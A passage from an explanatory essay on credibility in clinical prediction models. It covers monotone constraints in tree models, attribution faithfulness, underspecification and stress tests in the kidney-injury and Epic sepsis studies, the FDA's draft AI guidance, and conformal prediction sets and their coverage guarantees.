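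The tree first considers separating 0 courses from the rest, which gives average risks of 10% and 40%, in the right order. Separating 2 courses from the rest gives 30% on both sides, which doesn't improve the predictions, so the tree separates 0 courses instead. It then tries to separate 1 course from 2, which would give averages of 50% and 30%. The software rejects this split because risk would fall with the extra course, and both groups keep the shared value of 40%.

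The software checks each split and also passes limits down the tree, because later splits on other features can break the rule. Suppose the tree divides the patients with no antibiotics by age, and the few oldest have a rate of 45%. Without limits, an old patient would have a predicted risk of 45% with no antibiotics and 40% after one course. To set the limit, the software takes the midpoint of the first split's two values, 10% and 40%. No later leaf for patients without antibiotics may go above 25%, and no later leaf for the other patients may go below it, so the old patients without antibiotics get 25% instead of 45%.

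The midpoint rule is safe but stricter than necessary. In *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020) found the rule in LightGBM, another tree library, and proposed using the neighbouring leaf's value as the limit instead. In the example, this would let the prediction for the old patients rise to 40%. The software then has to recheck the limits whenever a later split changes a neighbouring leaf. On census data, the best version of their method cut prediction error by up to 1% early in training and by about 0.1% later.

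According to *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025), the XGBoost and LightGBM libraries restrict splits and leaf values as described here, while CatBoost also adjusts its leaf values in every boosting round to keep the whole model monotonic.

### When an explanation misreports the model

Ross and colleagues explicitly assume that constraining a model's explanations should change its behaviour if the explanations describe that behaviour faithfully. If they don't, training could improve the explanations without stopping the model from using the shortcut.

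Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested how far explanations reflect what a model has learned. They made three training sets from 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the confounded set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to predict the animal. In the balanced set it appeared on half of each, and the third set had no watermarks. They trained convolutional networks, a standard design for images, on each set.

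The networks trained on the confounded set used the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on test images with the same pattern and 0.79 on balanced ones. Networks trained on the balanced set had an AUC of about 0.89 on every kind of test image.

Clark and colleagues then applied five popular attribution methods and divided the average importance of a watermark pixel by that of a pixel in the whole image. If attributions showed what the networks had learned, this ratio should have been much higher for the confounded networks. It was about 2 for all the networks when the test image had a watermark, and about 1 when it didn't. Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the network came from the confounded or the balanced set explained 2% to 3%.

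The attributions also looked much like the output of an edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network. When the researchers reversed the brightness scale, so that dark pixels had high values, the pictures and the accuracy stayed the same. But two of the methods, Gradient SHAP and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, gave watermarked areas less importance than before, whichever set the network was trained on. A second experiment, which lightened or darkened whole photographs of animals and vehicles, gave similar results for four of the five methods.

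Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions depend far more on a feature's salience, meaning how much it stands out, than on whether it is informative. This doesn't quite show that attributions are wrong about what a network uses, because a balanced network may need to detect the watermark in order to discount it. Even networks trained without watermarks were affected by them, with AUC falling from 0.90 on clean images to 0.85 on confounded ones. The results still count against the attributions, which barely differed between the confounded networks, which depended on a shortcut, and the balanced networks, which didn't. The experiments covered only images, one family of networks and default settings.

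Defenders of the gradient penalty can reply that it doesn't use any of the five methods. Ross and colleagues call input gradients "necessarily faithful to the model", since they are derivatives of its output. Some of the salience effect also arises because Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP, unlike plain gradients, multiply gradients by the difference between each pixel and a reference value, here zero, so pixels with high values get more credit.

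But a gradient describes a model's behavior only at the point where it is measured. *Right for Better Reasons*, a later paper, argues that input gradients only approximate the model's decision boundary. This could matter for the storage code, which takes only the values 0 and 1. Suppose a network's score follows the S-shaped curve 1.1 / (1 + e^(−20(x − 0.5))), which is almost flat at 0 and 1 but rises steeply by 1.1 between them. The gradient is about 0.001 at both values, so the penalty would be close to zero. Yet ticking the box would add 1.1 to the score, as in the linear model that relies on the code.

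CREX instead computes attributions by deletion, which Clark and colleagues didn't test. It reruns the network on the changed text, so each attribution is a measured effect on the output. Deletion can miss redundant evidence, though. If a note mentions both the antibiotic and the code, and either is enough for a high prediction, deleting one at a time changes nothing and both attributions are zero. The uncertain term partly covers this by deleting all the marked evidence together and withholding its reward if the prediction doesn't change. Even so, closer agreement with the marks is weak evidence that the network has changed. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) found in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that constraining attributions raised agreement by up to 14 points on average but accuracy by at most 1.6.

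Monotone constraints avoid the objection because they apply to the prediction itself and need no explanation method. Anyone can check them by changing one feature for one patient and running the model again. In *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) ran this check on models that predict bladder cancer recurrence, using 435 patients from a British trial. In the data, patients with more advanced tumours had fewer recurrences, probably because they received stronger treatment. An unconstrained XGBoost model reproduced this pattern. Raising the tumour stage by one level lowered the predicted risk in 74.3% of cases, and adding carcinoma in situ, a flat but aggressive form of the disease, lowered it in 90.2%.

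The usual importance plot from SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the features, did not reveal the reversal because it shows how much a feature matters but not whether it raises or lowers the prediction. Abbas and colleagues found the reversal when they examined the signed SHAP values feature by feature. Monotone constraints on seven features guaranteed that no predictions were reversed, and the AUC was 0.723 with the constraints and 0.718 without them.

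An increasing constraint guarantees only that the prediction never falls as the feature rises, so a model can satisfy it by ignoring the feature. That is roughly what happened to tumour stage, which dropped to a median importance rank of 17th out of 18 features. Abbas and colleagues write that the constraint "silences" such features, and they consider this safer than a reversed effect. By the 2018 definition, however, a credible model should put weight on known features that are relevant.

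Other features can also carry the unwanted pattern. Abbas and colleagues left out composite scores that include tumour stage, because splits on those scores could have bypassed the constraint. In the invented hospital, an increasing constraint on the antibiotic would rule out a negative weight on it, but the model with all its weight on the storage code would still satisfy the constraint.

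## The view that credibility is earned by testing behaviour

Unticking box B in one patient's record and rerunning the model would show whether it depends on the storage code. People who judge credibility by behaviour extend that idea to the whole model. They write down what it must do, test whether it does, and treat how it reaches its predictions as secondary.

### Why an explanation may not justify a decision

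In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) recommend rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct way to earn health workers' trust and make a model's decisions transparent. Some advocates of explainable AI expect explanations to achieve these goals, but the paper argues that current methods can't be expected to do so for decisions about individual patients. It also warns against making explanations a condition of clinical use.

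A heat map laid over a chest X-ray shows which areas affected the prediction. A bright patch over the heart may mean that the network detected an enlarged heart, or that it responded to the brightness of the film there. The doctor has to guess which, and will tend to guess something medically sensible. The same map could accompany a right prediction or a wrong one, so it gives little reason to trust either. The watermark experiments by Clark and colleagues support this conclusion.

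Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* summarises Babic and colleagues' argument that an explanation added afterwards is a rationalisation, while the opaque model still makes the decisions. Users then believe they understand the model better, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding". A 2026 review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, still lists unstable results, disagreement between methods, poor fidelity to the model and too little clinical validation as problems.

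These arguments apply to explanations that a separate method produces for one prediction at a time. They are weaker against a linear model, whose weights are themselves part of the calculation. Explanations can also help developers who look at many patients together, as in the bladder cancer study by Abbas and colleagues, although that study needed a behavioural check to show how many predictions were wrong.

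### Many models behind one score

Ordinary validation is also a test of behaviour, but a weak one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explain why. Their paper, which a journal published in 2022, starts from a set F of models that a training procedure could return, such as all linear models with two weights, and a distribution P from which the training data come. The risk of a model f is its expected error on new cases from P:

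R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here X is a patient's features, Y is the outcome and ℓ is the error on one case. A held-out test estimates the risk R(f). Let F* be the set of models in F whose risk is close to the lowest possible. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different members of F*. The held-out test can't separate these models, so which one the procedure returns depends on something arbitrary. In a neural network this may be the random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training cases.

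The four models of the invented hospital all belong to F*. D'Amour and colleagues built a real example from genetic data, using linear models that predict pressure inside the eye. They grouped 4,054 genetic variants into 129 clusters of close correlates and made 1,000 models, each with a different selection of one variant per cluster. They trained all the models on 82,309 people whom they classed as British by genetic similarity. The models did about equally well on 9,662 other British people, but their errors differed far more from model to model on 14,898 people outside that group. The models' ranks on the two tests were barely correlated (rank correlation 0.135). The variants picked by a standard genetics tool did slightly better than random picks on the British test and no better on the other.

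Underspecification differs from a conflict between the training data and the model's purpose. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The ink carried information about the doctors' judgement, so the model with the best test score had to use it, and every retrained copy would share the fault. Forbidding the ink would lower the score. In the invented hospital, late entries in the antibiotic field create the same kind of conflict, because the storage code then predicts infection slightly better. When the two fields match exactly, the problem is one of underspecification, and the hospital can forbid the code without lowering the score.

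D'Amour and colleagues test whether a procedure is underspecified by retraining the model several times with small arbitrary changes, confirming that the copies score almost the same on ordinary held-out data, and then comparing them on stress tests. If their stress-test scores vary, and their ordinary scores don't predict which copies do badly, the procedure is underspecified. If the copies all get worse by the same amount, the cause is more likely a conflict.

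### Three kinds of stress test

A stress test checks a stated requirement, which D'Amour and colleagues call a contract, following Jacovi and colleagues.

A stratified test splits the held-out data into subgroups, such as age bands or skin types, and scores the model on each. It needs no new records and can reveal a model that works on average but fails for, say, patients from nursing homes. It would miss the storage code, because the pharmacy ticks the box for treated patients in every subgroup.

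A shifted test measures the average score on data that differ from the training data in some specific way. A developer can transform existing records or collect new ones from a different hospital or scanner, as in external validation. Records from a hospital with another order form would show which models use the code.

A contrastive test changes something in a single record and compares the model's predictions before and after. The test may require the prediction to stay the same or to move in a particular direction, as when Abbas and colleagues raised the tumour stage. In the invented hospital, only the model that relies on the antibiotic alone gives a treated patient the same risk when someone unticks the box.

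The contrastive test is the most precise and doesn't require waiting to see who falls ill. However, a tester has to suspect the storage code before thinking to untick it, and an edited record may describe a patient who could never exist.

### The kidney-injury experiment

D'Amour and colleagues applied their method to a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that is common in hospital patients. Tomašev and colleagues built the model in 2019 from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, collected between 2011 and 2015. It is a recurrent network, which reads a record step by step. Every six hours it estimates the risk of kidney injury in the next 48 hours. The original version predicted 55.8% of all episodes, and 90.2% of those that led to dialysis.

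Doctors diagnose kidney injury from changes in creatinine, a waste product measured in the blood. Most patients have creatinine measured in a routine early-morning round, while patients who worry the staff also have it measured later in the day. Kidney injury was about equally common at all hours, at 2.2% to 2.4% of six-hour periods. Among periods with a creatinine measurement, however, it was present in 6.2% between midnight and 6 a.m. and in 9.2% between 6 p.m. and midnight. A network can therefore learn to use the time of a test as a sign of how worried the staff are, but this association may not hold if the ward routine changes.

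The researchers trained 15 versions, using five random seeds for each of three types of recurrent cell (the unit that carries information from one step to the next). They scored each version by the area under the precision-recall curve, adjusted for how rare kidney injury is. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the share of injuries caught, and the area summarises the trade-off between them over all alarm thresholds. On ordinary test data, they report scores between 34.59 and 36.61 out of 100.

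They then edited the test records in two ways. One edit moved each patient's whole record to a different time of day. The other made the same change and also deleted blood tests not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury, leaving a basic panel of seven. If the networks relied on physiology alone, their predictions should hardly have changed. The table gives the lowest and highest score among the 15 networks for each part of the day.

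| Time of day | Original records | Times moved | Times moved and tests deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight to 6 a.m. | 34.42 to 35.63 | 33.52 to 35.16 | 32.29 to 34.25 |
| 6 a.m. to noon | 33.98 to 35.12 | 33.32 to 34.73 | 32.09 to 33.73 |
| Noon to 6 p.m. | 36.13 to 37.35 | 35.57 to 37.03 | 34.24 to 36.01 |
| 6 p.m. to midnight | 36.93 to 38.07 | 36.28 to 37.69 | 34.96 to 36.69 |

In every row, scores fell and the gap between the best and worst network grew, from about 1.2 points to between 1.6 and 2.0. (The 34.59 reported for the whole day doesn't seem to fit these figures, which put the weakest network at about 35.4, so it may be a misprint.) The losses are modest, and much of the spread comes from the type of cell. The five networks built from LSTM cells differed only in their seeds, and their overall scores after both edits were within half a point of each other.

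The individual decisions were much less stable. D'Amour and colleagues compared two of those LSTM networks, each with its own alarm threshold. When they moved early-morning measurements to the afternoon and deleted the extra tests, one network dropped 1,400 alarms and raised 394 new ones, while the other dropped 1,206 and raised 764. Only 423 of the dropped alarms and 103 of the new ones were the same in both, so about four-fifths of the dropped alarms and nine-tenths of the new ones occurred in just one network. Whether a patient triggered an alarm could thus depend on the random seed used in training, which has no medical meaning.

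The changed decisions were about half of one percent of the roughly 333,000 early-morning measurements in the test data. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that the edits also removed some real medical information, since kidney function varies over the day and the deleted tests are informative about a patient's health, so even a sound model would lose some accuracy. That could explain a general fall in the scores, but not why two networks with nearly equal scores changed their decisions for different patients.

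### Why averaging doesn't replace expert knowledge

If training could produce any of many models by chance, a developer could train several and average their predictions. This usually helps on ordinary test data, where every member of F* is nearly right and some of their errors cancel. After the data change, some members may be badly wrong. Once the pharmacy drops the storage code, the invented hospital's four models give a treated patient risks of 13%, 8%, 5% and 50%. The average is 19%, although the patient's true risk is still 13%.

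D'Amour and colleagues averaged 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. On ordinary images, the average improved steadily as they added more classifiers. On the stress tests, it took more classifiers for the average to beat the best single one, and on pixelated images even the average of all 50 did not. This comparison favours the single classifier, because the researchers could identify it only from the stress-test results. A hospital that hasn't run the test can't know which classifier to keep, so an average may be safer than one picked at random.

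D'Amour and colleagues recommend adding requirements until fewer models qualify. Their simplest illustration is a forecast made early in an epidemic, when infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. However carefully a model is fitted to them, they can't distinguish β = 0.3 and D = 10 from β = 0.7 and D = 2, because both give growth of 0.2 a day. Yet in the standard epidemic model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and less than 5% in the second. Measuring how long patients stay infectious can show which case applies.

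Requirements like this may not reduce accuracy, since F* already contains models that meet them. In the kidney study, the researchers retrained an LSTM without the time of day and it scored 36.8, slightly better than any of the original 15. But a small added component could still predict the time of day from the network's internal state with 85% accuracy, because other entries in the record reveal it. Deleting the storage code would likewise leave its information in the record if the hospital's label printer recorded a copy.

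The argument for testing therefore also supports some of the same use of domain knowledge that Wang and colleagues propose. D'Amour and colleagues name the explanation constraints of Ross and colleagues as a promising way to build in domain knowledge, and the clinician-approved constraints on the prostate cancer model are another. Relying on testing everything afterwards isn't realistic. When D'Amour and colleagues gave a set of stress tests to 100 language models that differed only in their seeds, a model's result on one test usually did little to predict its result on another. They conclude that each result applies to one trained model and can't be extended to the design it came from.

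The two views still differ on what counts as evidence of credibility once a model incorporates expert knowledge. Under the 2018 definition, the model is credible if its weights agree with that knowledge and its accuracy is competitive. Someone who judges by behaviour would take those weights as a good reason to expect the model to pass its tests, but would still run the tests.

### Credibility for a stated use

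The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance turns this approach into a procedure for drug companies. It covers AI models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs, including biological products such as vaccines. It excludes drug discovery and office tasks, such as drafting a submission, that don't affect patients or study results. The FDA assesses the credibility of a model's output in a particular context of use, meaning the model's specific role in answering a specific question, so the same model can be credible for one purpose and not for another.

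The procedure has seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including any other evidence that will bear on the answer.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Write a plan for establishing the credibility of the output in that context.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

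Model risk in step 3 combines the model's influence on the answer with the consequences of a wrong decision. In the guidance's first hypothetical case, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and earlier trials kept every participant in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company wants a model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. The model alone would decide and a mistake could kill someone, so influence, consequence and risk are all high. In the second case, a model inspects images of vials to check that each contains the right volume of an injectable drug. A wrong volume would also be serious, but the manufacturer separately measures a sample from every batch. This lowers the model's influence, so its risk is medium.

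The FDA wants stricter performance criteria and more detail when the risk is higher. The test data should be independent of the data used for development, for example from another trial or health system, and the company should explain why those data suit the context of use. If a person will act on the output, the company should evaluate the person and the model together. If a model falls short at step 7, the company can still collect stronger evidence, change the model, add safeguards, or reduce the model's influence by also relying on other evidence.

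The FDA also asks companies to describe a model's inputs, features and training, and to justify the choice of method. But a company could still meet the request for independent test data with records from a health system that happen to contain the same shortcut as the training data.

The guidance was still a draft when Davies (2026) described it in *The FDA* in February 2026. FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which lists drug guidances from 12 January to 20 October 2026, does not include a final version. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among senior staff had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. The list includes the final M15 guideline on using models in drug development, written by an international body that aligns drug regulation across countries. According to Crowell & Moring's law firm briefing, *Artificial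 Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026), M15 expressly covers AI models and sets expectations for checking them and for disclosing the limits of their training data.

### The Epic sepsis model

The FDA's draft doesn't cover a hospital's risk model, because the model doesn't support a drug submission. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offered its customers one such model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before it had been adequately tested. It was a penalised logistic regression, the same kind of model as those Wang and colleagues studied, and Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

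Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model independently in 2021 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alarm threshold they used, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the flagged patients had it. Epic objected that the test left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Tuning the threshold would trade missed cases against false alarms, but it couldn't raise the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

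Later studies suggested why the results differed so much. Lyons and colleagues (2023) compared nine hospitals in one network and found that the model tended to perform worse where sepsis was more common and patients had more coexisting illnesses. Kamran and colleagues (2024), again in Michigan, found an AUC of 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis, the AUC fell to about 0.5, no better than chance. Much of the model's apparent accuracy came from records of what staff had already noticed, as with the creatinine tests in the kidney study.

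Epic revised the model in 2022. The news site STAT reported that the new version used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and relied less on clinicians' antibiotic orders, and that Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before use. Reducing the model's reliance on antibiotic orders is the kind of constraint that D'Amour and colleagues recommend. Antibiotics are an established risk factor for *C. difficile*, but in a sepsis model an antibiotic order often means that a doctor has already diagnosed sepsis.

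Local training also limits what a validation study can establish, because each hospital then has different weights and a good result at one is only indirect evidence about the next. Even with fixed weights, a single good result may be weak evidence. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, studied models that predict the return of bowel cancer after surgery to remove its spread to the liver, using patients from six hospitals in five countries. Calibration was worse at hospitals whose patients and outcomes differed more from those in the training data. The rank correlation between dissimilarity and calibration error was 0.61 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. A model can therefore pass an external validation because the second hospital happens to be like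 the first. Bertsimas and colleagues suggest that hospitals choose a published model developed on patients with outcomes similar to their own, but a hospital can do this only after following its own patients long enough to know their outcomes.

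## The view that a credible prediction states its own uncertainty

A validation study measures how a model performs across thousands of patients, but a doctor uses the model on one patient at a time. *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences*, a review, points out that overall measures such as the AUC do not show how much confidence a single prediction deserves. On this view of credibility, every prediction should come with a measure of its uncertainty that a hospital can check against what later happens.

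### Why one risk figure may not be enough

One reason to report uncertainty with each risk estimate is that the estimates can be unstable. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, built two models of death within 30 days of a heart attack, one from 40,830 patients and the other from 500. They then retrained each model 10,000 times on random resamples of its own data (bootstrapping). For one patient, the small model estimated a risk of 24%, but 95% of its retrained copies gave estimates between about 8% and 58%. A doctor who sees only the 24% can't tell that the model is of little use for this patient.

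The spread can also change a decision. In another of their examples, a man would choose a biopsy for prostate cancer if his risk were at least 5%. The fitted formula gave 5.1%, but the average over the resampled models was 4.7%, which would lead him to decline. Riley and colleagues add that wide ranges would alert regulators to models built on too few patients and show which groups of patients the data represent poorly.

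In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, 22 of 23 health professionals at least slightly agreed that they needed to know how uncertain a recommendation was. The sample was small, and the finding covers what people asked for rather than how they used the information. Riley and colleagues don't recommend showing uncertainty ranges to every patient, because a single probability is already hard to explain and a range may cause anxiety without changing the treatment. *CURE-AI* argues that an uncertainty estimate helps only if it leads to a clinical action, such as collecting missing data or calling in a senior colleague.

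A range around a risk is also hard to check. The patient dies or survives, and nobody observes whether the true risk was between 8% and 58%. The range does not cover every way a model can go wrong, either. In the invented hospital, bootstrapping could produce a narrow range around 13% for a treated patient, although the four equally accurate models would give risks from 5% to 50% once the order form changed.

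### A probability, a set or a refusal

Other expressions of uncertainty, such as a calibrated probability, are easier to check. A ward can compare the predicted probabilities with the share of patients who later catch the infection.

A prediction set lists the answers that are plausible at an error rate the user chooses. For a yes-or-no outcome such as infection, it can contain "infected", "not infected", both or neither. The hospital checks these sets by measuring their coverage, which is how often they contain the true answer.

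Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, argue that medical models should be able to output "I don't know", so that staff can gather more data or ask an expert. One way to train for this assigns a loss of 0 to a right answer, 1 to a wrong answer and c, between 0 and 1, to "I don't know". If the most likely answer has probability p, the average loss from answering is 1 − p, so the model should output "I don't know" whenever p is below 1 − c. With c = 0.1, it would output "not infected" for a patient with a 5% risk of infection and "I don't know" for one with a 13% risk. The rule depends on calibrated probabilities, and in this form it assigns the same loss to a missed infection as to a false alarm.

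### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal prediction in the 1990s as a way to build prediction sets around any model. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most widely used version, split conformal prediction, which takes a finished model and does the following:

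1. Set aside n patients with known outcomes whom the model never saw in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that grows as a label fits a patient less well. For a classifier, a common choice is 1 minus the model's probability for that label.
3. Compute the score of each calibration case, using the outcome that the patient really had.
4. For a new patient, try each possible label in turn and compute its score. The label's p-value is

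   p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large) / (n + 1)

5. Keep every label whose p-value is above α, the chosen error rate.

A small p-value means that few calibration cases fitted their true outcomes as badly as the new patient fits the label.

Suppose the invented hospital counts each patient's days on antibiotics in the past month. In the training data, the average is 10 days for infected patients and 2 for the rest. The score is the distance, in days, between the patient's count and the average for the label. Of the 19 calibration cases, four have a score of 0, nine have 1, two have 2, two have 3, one has 4 and one has 5.

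Patient A took antibiotics for 12 days, 2 days from the infected average. Six calibration scores are at least 2, so the p-value for "infected" is 7/20, or 0.35. The distance from the uninfected average is 10 days, and no calibration score is that large, so the p-value for "not infected" is 1/20, or 0.05. The table adds two more patients and uses an error rate of 10%.

| Patient | Days on antibiotics | p-value, infected | p-value, not infected | Prediction set |
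|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.35 | 0.05 | infected |
| B | 18 | 0.05 | 0.05 | empty |
| C | 6 | 0.15 | 0.15 | infected, not infected |

Patient C lies halfway between the groups, so neither label can be ruled out, and a laboratory test would be sensible. Patient B resembles neither group, so the prediction set is empty. Eighteen days is far more than usual even for infected patients, so B may have an unusual illness or an error in the record. Kompa and colleagues treat an empty set as a form of refusal to predict.

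With 19 calibration cases, no p-value can be lower than 0.05, so if the hospital asked for an error rate of 4%, every patient's prediction set would contain both labels.

### The guarantee, and what it averages over

If the new patient is no different in kind from the calibration cases, the set contains the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α. When the new patient's score for the true outcome is ranked with the 19 calibration scores, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. At α = 0.1, the set omits the true outcome only when that score is one of the two largest, which happens 2 times in 20. Ties can only make omissions rarer. Without ties, the coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

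This assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the patients is equally likely. The assumption holds when patients are drawn independently from one unchanging population, but it may fail when some arrive after a new order form or a change in admissions policy.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the model, but a bad model produces sets that are too large to be useful. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, predicted which of two species an iris belonged to from the length of its sepals, the leaf-like parts under the petals. They made 1,000 predictions at a target of 92%, each from a different random sample of flowers. A score based on the nearest flowers produced sets that included the right species 96% of the time, but only 164 of them named it alone, and 795 listed both species. A score based on each species' average produced sets that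 included the right species 92% of the time and named it alone in 441 cases.

The 92% describes how often the method's sets are right, not the chance that any single set is right. For example, a set that lists both species is certain to be right, and an empty set is certain to be wrong. Shafer and Vovk compare a 95% set to a bet at odds of 19 to 1 that a person can safely offer before anyone has seen the data but may want to withdraw afterwards.

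The average is also taken over random draws of the calibration cases. With only 19 cases, a 90% target and no ties, about one hospital in twelve would get prediction sets with long-run coverage below 80%. A few hundred cases would make that very unlikely.

Most importantly for medicine, the guarantee is an average over patients. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose statements are right for 95% of all patients but for none of those under 25. Accuracy can also differ in this way between outcomes. The model that relies on the antibiotic alone gives a risk of 13% to patients who have had the drug and 5% to the rest. If three patients in eight have had it, 8% of all patients catch the infection. With the common classifier score, a large calibration set and an error rate of 10%, every patient's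 prediction set is then "not infected", which is right for 92% of patients but wrong for everyone who catches the infection.

The hospital can prevent this by calibrating each outcome separately, comparing the label "infected" only with calibration patients who were infected. In this example every set would then contain both labels, because a model that predicts only 5% or 13% can't separate the infected from the rest. A ward deciding whom to test first would learn more from the two probabilities than from the sets.

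Patients would prefer a guarantee that holds for people exactly like them. Barber and colleagues explain that such a guarantee is impossible without further assumptions when features vary continuously, because no amount of data can exclude an abrupt change at one patient's exact features. For a numerical outcome, such as blood pressure, a method with this guarantee would need intervals of infinite average length. They also considered a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in any group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to require 99.5% coverage overall, since even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would make up at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that this is essentially the best any method can do.

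A hospital can get a guarantee for groups it names in advance by calibrating each one separately. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) groups intensive-care patients by whether staff recorded a particular measurement. Separate calibration leaves fewer calibration cases per group. The guarantee also requires exchangeability within each group, which a move to another hospital can break.

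### Conformal credibility and confidence

Some users want one answer instead of a set. Gammerman and Vovk (2008), in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, predict the label with the largest p-value and attach two numbers to it:

- Credibility is the largest p-value over the possible labels.
- Confidence is 1 minus the second largest.

Patients A and B both have a confidence of 0.95, but A has a credibility of 0.35 and B has a credibility of 0.05. Confidence is high whenever the alternatives fit badly, even if the best answer also fits badly, as B's low credibility indicates. Credibility is also the smallest error rate at which the prediction set is empty, so A's set becomes empty at 35%.

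A credibility of 0.35 is ordinary, because for a typical patient the true label's p-value is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It does not mean that the answer has a 35% chance of being right. Only a very low credibility is a warning. Gammerman and Vovk give an example from a collection of handwritten digits, in which their program classified a 6 as a 4 with a confidence of 98.93% and a credibility of 1.43%. They interpret the low credibility to mean that the image was strange, and perhaps very different from everything in the training data.

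The warning depends on the choice of score. When Shafer and Vovk applied three scores to one iris with an unusually long sepal, all three gave the right species, but with credibilities of 8%, 32% and 100%. The invented hospital would have the same problem if it replaced the distance in days with 1 minus the probability from a linear model whose predicted risk rises with every day on antibiotics. Patient B would then have a higher predicted risk than A and would fit the label "infected" at least as well, so the warning would disappear.

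The 2018 definition of credibility applies to a whole model and depends on whether its weights favour known features. Conformal credibility applies to one prediction and measures how closely the patient resembles earlier patients, without needing a list of risk factors. A model can therefore do well on one and badly on the other. For example, suppose the model that puts all its weight on the storage code is used with the common classifier score. After the pharmacy drops the box, a treated patient gets the same 5% risk and the same p-values as an untreated one, so the prediction "not infected" has ordinary credibility. A distance score that used both inputs could detect the change, because the combination of antibiotic and no code would be far from anything in the calibration data. Conversely, a model that relies only on established risk factors will still produce predictions of low credibility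 for patients who are unusual enough.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

When the patients change, exchangeability fails, and so does the guarantee. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore it for the case in which p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. They give each calibration case a weight according to how common such patients are in the new population:

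w(x) = likelihood of features x in the new population / likelihood of x in the old one

The p-value of a label then becomes

p = (w of the new patient + sum of w over calibration cases with scores at least as large) / (w of the new patient + sum of w over all calibration cases)

If all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary formula.

Suppose a second hospital takes 60% of its patients from nursing homes, compared with 20% at the first. A nursing-home patient has a weight of 3 and anyone else has 0.5. If 4 of the 19 calibration cases came from nursing homes, the calibration weights add up to 19.5. Suppose also that a nursing-home patient at the second hospital has spent 12 days on antibiotics, like patient A. No calibration score is as large as this patient's score for "not infected", but the p-value is still 3/22.5, or 0.13. That is above 0.10, so the set now contains both labels. The same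 happens for every nursing-home patient at the second hospital, because with only four nursing-home calibration cases their p-values cannot fall below 0.13.

The effective sample size, a standard measure of this loss of information, is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 9.6, so the 19 cases count as about half that many. One example in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) has a group with a weight of about 21. Any guarantee that scales with the largest weight is then only as strong as it would be with a calibration set about 21 times smaller.

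Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, aiming for 90% coverage. After they shifted the test data, ordinary sets covered 82.2% of cases and weighted sets covered 90.8%, although the weighted coverage varied more between repetitions. They used the true weights, which they knew because they had created the shift.

A hospital has to estimate the weights w. It can train a classifier to tell its own records from the original hospital's, since the classifier's odds are proportional to w and the constant cancels out of the p-value. This requires many local records, though not their outcomes, and calibration cases from the original hospital, which a model's supplier may not share.

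The other requirements are harder to meet. Every kind of patient at the new hospital must also occur in the old data. The combination "antibiotic yes, code no" never occurred in training, so for a model that uses both features, its weight would be infinite and no calibration case could represent it. The distribution p(y | x) has to be the same in both places, too. A difference in treatment, in the strain of the bacterium or in what staff record under the same field name would break that assumption, and the hospital couldn't detect the change from its features alone.

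### Adjusting the error rate as outcomes arrive

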